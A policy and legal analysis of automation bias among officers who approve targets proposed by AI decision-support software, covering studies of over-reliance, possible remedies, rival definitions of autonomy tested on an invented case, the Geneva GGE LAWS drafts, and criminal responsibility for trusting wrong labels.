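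Training does not remove the bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors given suggestions without planted errors scored 84.9%. Those given suggestions with errors planted in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the errors lowered scores on the flawed ones by about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped. The West Point cadets' resistance to wrong advice suggests that training has an effect, but doesn't prove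 it either.

What people first see a system do also affects how much they rely on it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. When later ones were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. In another study in Romeo and Conti's review, people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underrated it. A targeting course that opens with the supplier's best demonstrations could therefore increase reliance and errors, while one that opens with failures could produce algorithm aversion.

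Training takes hours before deployment and adds no time to each review beyond the extra checking it prompts, but it goes out of date. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe how Boeing added new flight-control software to the 737 Max without adequately telling pilots how it worked. Two crashes followed, killing 346 people. If developers retrain a target-recognition model during a war, reviewers trained on the earlier version may be watching for mistakes that the model no longer makes.

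### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Before the software shows its label, an officer could watch the drone video and write down what they think the vehicle is. The officer can then compare that answer with the label, and any disagreement is on record.

In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested three forms of what psychologists call cognitive forcing on 199 people choosing substitutes for ingredients in meals. Participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited for it, or had to request it. According to Romeo and Conti, these methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions significantly more than simple explanations did. Participants found them more demanding and liked them less.

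The method has done less well with harder professional judgements. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant experiment on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias. Romeo and Conti also describe a study of 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists. Seeing the AI's reading first made the doctors more accurate overall but also more swayed by its errors. Doctors who judged first sometimes clung to their own mistakes, or grew complacent once the AI had agreed with them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) also warns that people can cling to a mistaken first view, and that compulsory checks can become a formality.

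In targeting, asking officers to judge each object before seeing the software's label seems likely to become a formality. The queue contains only objects that the software took for targets, so the officer already knows what it recommends. An officer asked to identify each vehicle unaided may learn to type "launcher" every time and usually be right. Mixing in objects that the software had rejected would prevent this, but the officer would then spend time on things nobody proposed to strike. Judging first also can't reveal a family that the software failed to detect, unless the officer looks at the whole scene.

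An experiment on assigning uncrewed vehicles to missions gives a rough idea of how much time a recommendation saves. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), participants took about 14 seconds to choose a vehicle unaided and under 12 with a recommendation. The unaided rounds were practice, which probably explains some of the gap. Even so, a force that asks for an unaided judgement before showing the recommendation gives up much of the time saved.

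### Showing reasons, doubts or sources

The same experiment tested whether people catch more mistakes when they can see the software's reasoning. The 131 students each handled 200 missions with a recommender that was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, graphs showed how it had scored each vehicle. If it had overlooked a relevant factor, such as rain, the symbol for that factor was missing from the graph, so an attentive user could spot the mistake.

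| | Basic display | Reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | about 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

Participants told good advice from bad more accurately when they could see the reasoning behind it, but almost entirely because they accepted more of the good advice. If targeting staff behaved the same way, they would approve more genuine targets, a little faster, and about as many mistaken ones as before. A commander might reasonably want a display that shows the system's reasoning, but it would not make human approval a better safeguard against mistaken strikes.

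Half of the students also saw whether the recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and they knew that these labels meant 90% and 60%. The labels were accurate but had no overall effect on performance. In effect, they shifted scrutiny away from the confident mistakes, as participants rejected 74% of the wrong advice labelled "somewhat" confident but only 64% of the wrong advice labelled "highly" confident. *Engaging with AI* (2025), however, reports that showing the AI's confidence significantly improved people's reliance on it, although they still tended to follow it when it was wrong.

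Explanations can also make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a language model. When the model was wrong, participants agreed with it 78.2% of the time if it gave only its answer and 82.8% if it added an explanation. Agreement fell to 68.2% when the model gave links to sources instead of an explanation, even though participants opened a link in only about 28% of those cases. With both sources and an explanation, agreement was 76.9%.

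Romeo and Conti found a similar pattern in the studies they reviewed. In one study, 92 radiologists saw heat maps marking the parts of an image that led to an AI's suggestion. The maps improved accuracy when the suggestion was right but tended to promote over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists focused on the marked areas and neglected the rest. A box drawn around a vehicle in a drone video could have the same effect on an officer. According to *AI Watchdog*, five experiments with 731 people found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task alone.

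For a target-recommendation system, this evidence favours giving the officer the video, the date of the satellite image and the intercept itself rather than a paragraph on why the software chose the target. Removing the recommendation and leaving only the information is less clearly helpful. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found signs that people scrutinised extra information more closely when they had no recommendation, but the information improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it. This counts against Villar's preference for software that only displays what sensors have gathered.

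In the factual-question experiment, adding sources raised the average time people took to answer from 1.05 to 1.24 minutes when the model was right, and from 0.89 to 1.39 minutes when it was wrong. This is useful because most of the extra time was spent on the model's wrong answers. Richer displays can also tire people. The US Army's aeromedical laboratory, USAARL, found that transparent displays increased the workload of 24 Army aviators, but the students in the vehicle task reported a lower workload when they could see the reasoning.

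### A second reviewer, or fewer approvals an hour

A second reviewer adds little if both people miss the same errors, and seeing the first officer's approval could make that more likely. Some of the radiologists and cardiologists became similarly complacent after the AI agreed with them. A force could give the second reviewer the raw sources and withhold both the label and the first officer's decision.

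The US Navy has long had several people work on each identification. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that several qualified sailors help identify each radar track on Aegis, the Navy's air-defence system, and can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. This practice did not prevent the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655. The disaster shows that a group can be wrong together, although a single case under extreme stress can't show how many mistakes the practice has prevented.

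A cap on approvals per hour guarantees time for checking without trying to change how anyone thinks. Romeo and Conti cite one experiment in which less time to decide increased the influence of the AI's suggestion, and another in which more time reduced it. But a cap gives an officer no reason to use the time. The officer who described 20-second Lavender reviews was handling only dozens of names a day.

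The earlier example of 20 reviewers working ten hours each can show how much time the remedies add. The extra minutes below are illustrative, except for the one-fifth increase for opening sources, which roughly matches the increase in the factual-question experiment. The last row assumes that every review ends in approval.

| Arrangement | Minutes of review per target | Targets a day with 20 reviewers | Reviewers needed for 1,000 targets a day |
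|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 12 | 1,000 | 20 |
| One review with sources opened | 14.4 | 833 | 24 |
| Own judgement first | 16 | 750 | 27 |
| Two full independent reviews | 24 | 500 | 40 |
| Cap of two approvals an hour | 30 | 400 | 50 |

A force can make time for checking by slowing its operations or adding staff. Fifty reviewers is a small number compared with the 2,000 staff who supported the 2003 targeting cell, though few of those staff reviewed targets. But trained reviewers may be hard to find. Bode notes that militaries such as Japan's and Britain's struggle to recruit and see AI as a way to cover the shortage.

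If the force accepts a lower tempo instead, the software's own ranking will probably determine which 400 of the 1,000 recommendations anyone looks at. A cap can therefore make each approval more careful while increasing the software's influence over which targets come up for approval.

### Changing the institution

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue that automation bias arises at three levels (the user, the design and the organisation) and can be addressed at each. Their organisational case compares Aegis with the Army's Patriot. The two systems have similar automatic modes, but the services set them up differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said its training relied on rote drills. In some of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents, however, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the engagement of a misidentified track.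 One researcher they quote concluded that a semi-automatic system with inadequately trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system".

This comparison is the best support for blaming de facto autonomy on how systems are used, because operators of much the same technology had more or less room for judgement depending on doctrine, staffing and training. But it covers only two services and a handful of accidents, and the doctrines were not randomly assigned.

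Small administrative choices may matter as much as doctrine. The International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested annotations and were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. A form that officers must fill in to reject a target, but not to approve one, would likewise make rejection take more effort. Requiring the same written reason for both decisions would remove that difference, but would add a minute or so to every approval. Bengio and colleagues also mention "reliance drills", which are periodic tests of an organisation's staff for over-reliance.

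Yee-Kuang Heng looks at how governments decide whether to go to war, and proposes better AI education, people whose job is to challenge assumptions, and institutions with internal audit trails. These proposals are untested, and a cabinet has more time to argue than a targeting cell, but the idea of a designated challenger would still apply to targeting. In the Minab case, the software reportedly issued alerts about old data, but it seems nobody had the authority to make senior commanders heed them.

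### Would a force under fire keep the slower checks?

Remedies that slow operations are the easiest to drop when a war begins. The Army preferred Patriot's automatic mode because it was faster, and commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings about Iranian targets for the same reason. Forces may even plan to relax control. A British defence paper that Bode quotes describes the ability to vary how actively operators control a system as "a fundamental enabler to tempo". If forces abandon checks whenever speed matters, peacetime trials are a poor guide to how they will approve strikes in war.

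Armed forces already accept delay under fire. Rules of engagement can require a crew to hold its fire until it has identified a target or obtained permission from a higher commander, even when waiting is dangerous. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita list such rules, along with weapon-control and airspace orders, among the controls that the American services write for each theatre of war. A commander could use the same orders to require a second independent review or a minimum review time. Officers would then be under orders to check, so the check would not depend on their diligence at the end of a shift.

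The comparison is imperfect because every commander has a stake in those controls, which Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe as a way to reduce the risk of killing one's own side. Even so, the Patriot shootdowns happened while they were in effect. Checks that protect foreign civilians have fewer defenders inside the military. In Somalia, for example, a president loosened the requirement of near certainty that no civilians would be harmed.

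Whether approval can be slowed also depends on the target. A sensible rule would not make an air-defence crew wait for a second opinion, but a strike on a building can usually wait. The school in Minab stood beside a naval base that had been on the map for years, so an exemption for urgent threats need not have covered the strike. Commanders who wanted thousands of targets in the first days of a war might well have claimed the exemption anyway.

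## How could autonomy be defined by what the human actually does?

If commanders are likely to drop slower checks when a war begins, states could instead redefine autonomy so that a system counts as autonomous whenever the person approving its recommendations does too little. Such a rule is an actual-role test, which classifies a system by what the human does in use rather than the role assigned on paper.

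Several writers have proposed criteria that could serve as such a test, though most did so for other purposes, such as ranking forms of control or deciding which diplomatic talks should cover which systems. Their proposals are easier to compare when each is treated as a yes-or-no rule and applied to the same invented case.

In this case, an officer approves 90 recommendations in two hours, at 80 seconds each. They arrive one at a time on a screen that shows a location, a label and a confidence score, but not the drone video, satellite picture or intercept behind them. The software is right about 90% of the time in these conditions, and nine of the 90 recommendations are wrong. The officer could have rejected any of the 90 but rejected none. A crew fires only after the officer approves.

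A "yes" below means the human does too little under the rule, even if its author would not call the system autonomous.

### Rules about who does which task

Sharkey, whose work on fast and slow reasoning shaped the early debate, divides the supervision of weapons into five levels. Slightly simplified, they are:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses which to attack.
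3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks a target, but a person can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks a target without further human involvement.

A yes-or-no rule needs a line somewhere on this scale. Under the US directive, a weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator supervises it and can override it, so the American line falls between levels 3 and 4. Sharkey objects to level 3, so a rule based on his view would put the line between levels 2 and 3. The officer in the invented case works at level 3, so the system is autonomous by Sharkey's line but not by the American one.

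The levels describe how a force divides up the work, but they can be a poor measure of how much the human contributes. Suppose the same software showed the officer 200 candidates and the officer picked the 90 with the highest scores. That would be level 2, on the acceptable side of both lines, but the software would have determined the outcome just as much as before. Level 3 can also be less worrying than it looks. If planners chose a fixed target weeks earlier after studying it closely, the officer may only need to confirm that nothing has changed.

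Blanchard and Bruun think a system's category depends partly on its configuration, rules of engagement and operational command, and say that distinctions between autonomous weapons and decision-support software may have to be "dynamic or use-case specific". The Patriot missile system, for example, changes category when its crew switches between manual and auto-fire modes.

Under this definition, a system is autonomous if, under its present settings and orders, it engages the targets it selects without waiting for a person. A Patriot battery is autonomous in auto-fire mode but not in manual mode. The system that gives the officer 90 recommendations is not autonomous either, because no target is engaged until the officer approves.

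A rule about modes does not capture how much a crew can check. It would classify the 2003 friendly-fire engagements that Patriot crews confirmed in semi-automatic mode as not autonomous, even if those crews had no realistic chance of noticing the mistake. But Blanchard and Bruun do not offer their example as a complete test. They also want policymakers to examine what the hardware and software make possible, including any connection to a weapon, and the thresholds for authorising an attack. If a commander connected the software to a launcher and waived approval for scores above 0.95, the system would be autonomous for targets above that score and decision-support software for the rest.

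Villar would draw the line earlier, at the point where software turns data into a target profile ready for engagement. She distinguishes human control, which includes the ability to intervene in time, from human judgement, which means applying the law to the particular circumstances. An officer who can reject a target has some control but may have nothing on which to exercise judgement. Villar calls approval under those conditions "nominal input".

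Under a rule based on Villar's argument, the answer is yes whenever the software generates the recommended target. The answer is therefore yes in the invented case, but it would also be yes if an officer spent a whole day investigating each recommendation. The rule covers nearly every target-recommendation system, since these systems all propose targets. It is only loosely an actual-role test because it depends on what the software does, although Villar's reasons concern the human.

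### Rules about whether the human can judge

Campaigners and many states have proposed a standard of meaningful human control, which requires human control over force to be substantive and not a formality. Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises new weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Its background paper for the Geneva talks in April 2016 based the idea on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise substantive control.

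The paper lists four elements that contribute to control:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent to its users.
- The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the place where it will operate.
- A person makes a timely judgement and can intervene in time.
- Someone is accountable, both for the particular attack and for the wider system that produced the technology and the information.

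Article 36 also suggested a working definition of autonomous weapons as weapon systems that have elements of autonomy and lack the necessary human control. This is closer to a test of the human's actual role than the proposals about modes or tasks, because the definition itself includes human control. But the paper does not specify how much of each of its four elements of human control is enough. Article 36 describes the word "meaningful" as opening a space for negotiation, so a government could accept all four elements and set the threshold very low.

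In the invented case, the officer can refuse each strike, and having the officer's name on the record helps with accountability. The second element, information, is the weakest, since a label and a map position show little about who is near the vehicle or what it is doing. On any reasonably demanding threshold, the answer is yes. Article 36 accepts that the information may come from a wider network of people and machines, but someone must still understand enough of it to make an informed judgement.

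The words "individual attacks" also matter because Article 36 was worried that greater autonomy would broaden the idea of an attack until a single legal judgement covered many strikes over a large area. The officer at least considers the 90 targets separately. Approving all 90 with one click would raise this concern as well.

In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) adapt a condition that the ICRC set for autonomous weapons to decision-support software, whose main danger is that it distorts what people believe. Decision-makers must be able to assess whether the software's picture of the situation is correct, reach a considered and well-informed judgement on its recommendation, evaluate the likely effects of acting on it, and filter the software's advice. If they lack any of these abilities, the system counts as autonomous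 under the rule.

The officer in the invented case can formally filter the advice by pressing "reject". But without access to the sources, the officer cannot assess whether the software has perceived the vehicle correctly, so the case fails at the first condition. Amoroso and colleagues call this a "procedural façade of control". They argue that the human is there partly as a fail-safe, to catch failures that the machine cannot correct, and that a signature alone does not do this. They still keep decision-support software and autonomous weapons in separate categories. For them, a yes means that the system lacks meaningful human control, a fault that a force could remedy without reclassifying the software as a weapon.

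Time can run short for two reasons. In nuclear early warning, the shortage is inherent, because a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. If faster software saved time, leaders would have to spend some or all of it making sure that the warning was not a false alarm. In Gaza, according to the press reports that Amoroso and colleagues rely on, superiors created the shortage. Sources told +972 Magazine that automation had raised target production from 50 a year to 100 a day, and that reviewers felt pressure to keep up. A commander can relieve a shortage that the command created, but the verdict is the same in both cases, because an officer who has no time to judge lacks the ability to do so.

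The words "in a position to" limit this rule to the officer's opportunity to check, whether or not the officer takes it. An officer with half an hour and a full set of sources satisfies the rule even if they never open the video. That suits a regulator who wants to set conditions in advance, but it does not quite match step 4 of the argument for de facto autonomy, because an unused opportunity to check has no effect on which targets the force strikes.

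### What counts as "intervention"?

The wording that states have negotiated in Geneva could already contain an actual-role test, depending on what "intervention" means. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS uses the phrase "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks", where the tasks are identifying, selecting and engaging a target.

Drafters reached that phrase after several versions. The July 2024 version, which Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) reproduces and welcomes, covered weapons that could select and engage a target after activation "without further intervention by a human operator". By November 2024, drafters had changed "operator" to "user" and added the words about the execution of tasks. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that the chair later changed "user" back to "operator" and restored the word "identify",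 which an intermediate draft had dropped.

The definition of "operator" could affect whose actions count as human intervention. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes the US directive's definition of an operator as a person "who operates a platform or weapon system". An intelligence officer at a headquarters desk may operate neither. If negotiators used the word in the American sense, the officer's 90 approvals might not count as interventions by an operator. The only intervention would then come from the crew that fires, who may know even less about the target. However, the Geneva text has no such definition, and the September 2026 wording refers more loosely to a human being operating the system.

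The phrase "these tasks" causes a different problem. If the definition covers only systems that identify, select and engage without a human, then one human act in any of the three tasks takes a system outside it. A manufacturer could avoid the definition by adding a button to the identification step and having someone press it every time. Sari discusses this concern in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) and proposes treating selection as a single process that includes identification, so that a token act at one stage would be less likely to change the classification. He still places decision-support tools outside the definition, because they inform targeting decisions that humans make.

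On the first reading of the phrase, any approval is an intervention, because the officer acts on a particular target after the software has proposed it and no strike happens without that act. SIPRI, which published Blanchard and Bruun's comparison, likewise concluded that the characterisation in the rolling text would not cover AI-enabled decision-support systems.

The rest of the December draft gives this reading some support. It specifies that setting a target's parameters does not take a system outside the definition, but it does not say the same about careless approval. It also includes automation bias in a later list of problems that states should prevent and mitigate, which suggests that the drafters saw over-reliance as a defect in human involvement rather than the absence of it. On this reading, the invented case contains 90 interventions, however poor, so the answer is no.

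On the second reading, an approval counts as an intervention only if it is effective. Someone who initials every page of a contract without reading it has not intervened in the drafting. Similarly, perhaps an officer intervenes in the selection of a target only if their involvement can change which target the force strikes. The corresponding rule is that an approval counts only if the officer would probably have stopped the recommendation had it been wrong. In the invented case, the officer stopped none of the nine wrong recommendations, so the system counts as autonomous under this rule.

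This reading fits the purpose of the definition better, if that purpose is to pick out weapons for which no human really chooses the target. It also matches Article 36's premise about the fire button. In its comments on a later version, *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'*, Article 36 warns that automation bias creates a risk of "nominal human decision-making". But it raises this as a problem for the rules on control, and does not propose that a nominal decision should count as no intervention.

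The second reading judges an approval by its results, so it would also treat the approval as ineffective if an officer studied every source for an hour but missed the mistakes because the images were misleading. Most people would hesitate to say that no human had intervened in that case. A fairer version might require only a reasonable chance of catching an error, but that would bring it close to the rule from Amoroso and colleagues.

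#### How the September wording affects the two readings

The September 2026 wording classifies systems by what they are capable of doing, which widens the gap between the two readings. If any approval counts as an intervention, this wording adds systems that could fire with the approval step switched off. If only effective approval counts, it might add far more, because almost any recommendation software connected to a weapon could work with an officer who approves everything.

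The second reading also requires the recommendation software and the weapon to belong to one system. Sari explains in EJIL: Talk! that earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to operate. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it, and the same is arguably true of recommendation software. The September text refers to weapons and components "operating together". The chair said this meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it, because components can operate together in much looser and changing combinations. A program that nominates a vehicle as a target and a launcher that receives the vehicle's coordinates might be one such combination.

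#### What states proposed

In the last week of the talks, states debated an exception for weapons that attack a specific group of targets which people have already determined. This debate came close to the question of nominal approval. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session on 31 August, Bangladesh argued that human control should extend beyond defining a category to determining the specific targets. It preferred the words "a group of specific targets", as did Panama and Colombia. Ireland warned that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates.

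Neither Bangladesh nor Ireland proposed treating a nominal approval as no approval. Bangladesh's formula comes closest, since it requires a human to determine each target, but "determine" raises the same difficulty as "intervene". The officer in the invented case accepted 90 specific targets, which counts as determining them only if agreeing with a label is enough.

The final text kept the phrase "specific group of targets". According to the automatic United Nations transcript, the chair said it meant a grouping that personnel "have themselves determined". The word "themselves" gives some support to the stricter view that an officer who merely accepts the machine's selection has not determined anything. But the chair did not discuss cases in which software identifies the group first.

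### Changing one fact at a time

The next table applies each rule to the invented case and then to three variations. In the first, the officer has ten minutes for each recommendation instead of 80 seconds. In the second, the officer still has 80 seconds but can see the video, satellite picture and intercept. In the third, the software is right 99% of the time and everything else stays the same. A "yes" means the human's part is too small.

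| Rule | Original case | Ten minutes each | Sources shown | 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American line, between levels 3 and 4 | No | No | No | No |
| Sharkey's line, between levels 2 and 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blanchard and Bruun: settings and orders | No | No | No | No |
| Villar: software generates the target | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with less reason | Yes |
| Article 36: four elements of control | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
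| Amoroso and colleagues: ability to judge | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Any approval is an intervention | No | No | No | No |
| Only effective approval is an intervention | Yes | Probably yes | Depends on errors caught | Yes |

More time alone makes little difference, because someone with only a location, a label and a score soon runs out of things to check. The officer could use the ten minutes to phone the analyst who watched the video. That might change the verdict on effective approval, but the change would come from the added source. At ten minutes each, 90 reviews would also take 15 hours.

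Showing the sources is the only one of the three changes that could reverse a verdict. Whether it does depends on how much material the officer has to review. Eighty seconds may be enough to watch a short clip and see that a supposed rocket launcher is an ambulance, but it is not enough to establish from days of footage whether a man is a fighter. Under Villar's rule the answer is still yes, because the software generated the target, although her main objection, that the officer lacks context, is much weaker.

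If the officer had ten minutes and the sources, the answer under Article 36's elements and the rule from Amoroso and colleagues would probably be no, at least for targets that are fairly easy to identify. Under the effective-approval rule, the answer would depend on how the officer used the time and the sources. An officer who never opened the sources would have been able to judge but would have stopped none of the mistakes.

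Higher accuracy does not change any of the verdicts, though it may well save lives. Under Article 36's list, reliable technology is one element of control and does not replace the information the user needs. Amoroso and colleagues argue that high average accuracy does little to show whether the software is right in a particular case. The officer is also no better at stopping mistakes when the software makes fewer of them.

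Accuracy does affect how much the record reveals. Suppose a careful officer has a 60% chance of catching each wrong recommendation, independently of the others. They would miss all nine mistakes in the original case only about once in 4,000 such sessions, so a record of 90 approvals would be strong evidence that the officer being assessed was less careful than that. At 99% accuracy, there would be about one mistake among the 90, and the careful officer would miss it 40% of the time, so the same record would be almost useless as evidence of inattention.

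The verdict can also depend on whose work counts. Suppose an analyst watched every video for 15 minutes, removed the doubtful cases and sent the remaining 90 to the officer. The officer's approval is still ineffective, but if the rule covers everyone who handled the target, the analyst may have supplied the human judgement that the officer did not. Article 36's elements allow for this if the people who decide on the attack receive enough of what the analyst learned. A rule based on effective approval would have to specify whether it covers only the last person to approve or the whole chain.

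Orders can matter more than any of the facts in the table. Suppose a commander orders the officer to approve every recommendation that scores above 0.8, and all 90 do. The officer keeps the same screen and presses the same button. Under Blanchard and Bruun's approach, the answer could become yes, because the commander's order has replaced 90 individual decisions with one general decision. If any approval counts as an intervention, the answer remains no, even though the officer is no longer allowed to refuse.

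## What would change in law if such strikes counted as autonomous?

Counting such strikes as autonomous would change less for the approving officer than for the force that fields the software. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already requires people who approve strikes to check them, whatever the system is called. Criminal responsibility depends mostly on what the officer knew and intended, which a new label would not change. The label would matter mainly for duties that states have discussed in Geneva but that do not yet bind anyone, such as limits on the scale of an operation.

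### What the approver must already do

*Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper from the German Bundestag's research service, states that whenever a party to a conflict uses a weapon, it must distinguish military targets from civilians, keep the harm proportionate and take precautions before using force.

Under Additional Protocol I, an officer shown a vehicle labelled "rocket launcher" must do everything feasible to verify the target. The force must also choose a weapon and a method of attack that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, so accepting the software's suggested munition without considering a smaller one could breach the law even if the label is right. The officer must refuse the strike if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and must cancel it if the vehicle turns out to be an ambulance.

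The Protocol also requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if it is unclear whether they are one, and there is a similar presumption for buildings such as houses and schools. An officer who still has a real doubt when time runs out therefore can't treat the lack of time as permission to strike.

These rules do not bind every state in the same way. The United States and Israel have not ratified the Protocol, although the ICRC regards its main rules on precautions as customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined. Turkey, also outside the Protocol, stated for the record at the September talks that joining the consensus did not mean it accepted the group's wording as settled customary law, according to the automatic United Nations transcript.

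### What is feasible when a commander sets the tempo?

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Two of its protocols define feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Several states used similar wording when they joined Additional Protocol I.

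The hypothetical officer described earlier approves 90 recommendations in two hours, or one every 80 seconds. One person can check little in that time, so the officer might satisfy the duty to verify with only a minimal check. But the duty falls on everyone who plans or decides upon an attack, which can include the commander who allowed only two hours. If the force would have lost nothing by taking two days, longer reviews were practically possible. This reading is consistent with Human Rights Watch's argument that a party cannot shorten the time for checking and then use the lack of time as an excuse.

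The commander can reply that the tempo had a military purpose, since missile launchers may move or fire within the hour and destroying them quickly may save lives. That is a legitimate consideration under the definition, but it gives little reason to rush a strike on a fixed building on the same list. The naval base beside the school in Minab could not move, though its ships and personnel could have left.

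No treaty sets a minimum time for checking a target, so an investigator would have to compare the checks a force made with those it could have made using the staff, sources and time available. If the checks fell short, the state could be responsible for a breach of the law of armed conflict without anyone being guilty of a war crime, which normally requires a particular state of mind.

### Criminal responsibility for trusting a wrong label

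In *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, Coco (2023) considers a drone that patrols an area and misidentifies a civilian car as an enemy military vehicle. The drone requests permission to fire, and its operator agrees.

Under the Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), the obvious charge is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. The prosecutor must first show that the operator directed an attack. Coco treats this as arguable for someone who validates a machine's choice, and treats the operator's state of mind as the harder part. To be guilty, the operator must have known the facts that made the car civilian and meant to attack it anyway, and an operator who believed the label did not know those facts.

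Under the ICC's rule on mistakes of fact, a mistaken belief has to be honest but does not have to be reasonable, though judges may take a wildly unreasonable belief as a sign that it was not honest. Tim McFarland, a legal scholar whom Coco discusses, suggests that the court could treat wilful blindness as knowledge, which would cover an operator who suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it. No ICC judgment had adopted that reading when Coco wrote, and even under it the operator might lack the intent to attack civilians.

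Now suppose the vehicle was military but the drone failed to detect a family beside it. The relevant charge would be causing clearly excessive civilian harm. The prosecutor would have to prove that the operator actually judged the harm to be excessive, and someone who relied on the software's picture probably never made that judgement.

Other courts and national laws can set a lower standard of fault. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia allowed convictions for recklessness, meaning that the accused foresaw a possible result and accepted it. A state could also criminalize negligence, so that an operator could be guilty for failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. The table applies Coco's analysis to four versions of the operator who approved the strike on the civilian car.

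| The operator's state of mind | ICC: intent and knowledge | Recklessness | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a civilian car | Could be guilty | Could be guilty | Could be guilty |
| Suspected an error but did not look | Probably not guilty | Could be guilty | Could be guilty |
| Trusted the label when a reasonable operator would have looked | Not guilty | Not guilty | Could be guilty |
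| Looked carefully, but the images were misleading | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

Automation bias therefore works as a defence under the two stricter standards. The more operators trust the software, the less likely they are to have foreseen a mistake, so an operator who had doubts is at greater legal risk than one who never considered that the software might be wrong. Training would presumably weaken the defence, since operators who have learned how often the software confuses cars with military vehicles will find it harder to deny knowing of the risk.

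Cases where the operator knows only the overall error rate are harder. Suppose an operator knows that one label in ten is wrong and approves 50 vehicles without checking any. Each label is probably right, but if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is over 99%. In the Jean-Pierre Bemba case in 2009, ICC judges required awareness close to certainty. The operator is nearly certain that the batch contains an error, but not that any particular vehicle is mislabelled. Coco's analysis deals with single strikes, so it does not settle which kind of awareness should count. Recklessness is easier to argue, because the operator has accepted a known risk each time. The same question would arise for commanders who authorised the use of a list they knew was about 90% accurate, as officers have described happening in Gaza.

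Prosecutors could try to charge the commander instead. The ICC Statute makes commanders responsible for failing to prevent or punish crimes by forces under their control, but on the usual view a human subordinate must have committed a crime. If the operator lacked the required intent, there may be no such crime, and the commander would not be liable on this basis. A few scholars would extend the doctrine to harm caused by the weapon itself, but Coco finds no support for this in case law.

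Coco reaches much the same conclusions whether the operator approves the strike or merely fails to veto one that the drone has already begun. Calling an approved strike autonomous would therefore leave the operator's liability largely unchanged. It might even help the defence, which could argue that nobody "directs" an attack that the law attributes to a machine. A clause in the December 2025 rolling text addresses this argument by stating that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

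Closing the gap would mean changing criminal law rather than the definition of autonomy. Coco suggests that lawmakers consider offences that require only negligence, or no mental element at all, with lower sentences than for intentional crimes. Such offences could encourage operators to take more care, but they would also mean punishing people who meant no harm, possibly for errors that their commanders' timetable made likely.

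### What the Geneva text would add

In its December 2025 text, the GGE on LAWS attached duties to its definition of autonomous weapon systems. Those duties would extend to a target-recommendation system if states treated it as an autonomous weapon system. The right-hand column below is an interpretation, because the drafters wrote the duties for weapons.

| Measure in the December 2025 text | Strength | Possible meaning for recommendation software |
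|---|---|---|
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | "needed" | A person who can assess the target in law, beyond agreeing with a label |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | "should" | A cap on strikes per operation, or use against launchers but not houses |
| Legal review, and a fresh review after significant modifications | "should" | Lawyers examine the software before use and again after major retraining |
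| Measures against automation bias | "should" | Training, better displays or a second reviewer |
| Internal mechanisms for investigating incidents | "must" | An inquiry into mistaken strikes |

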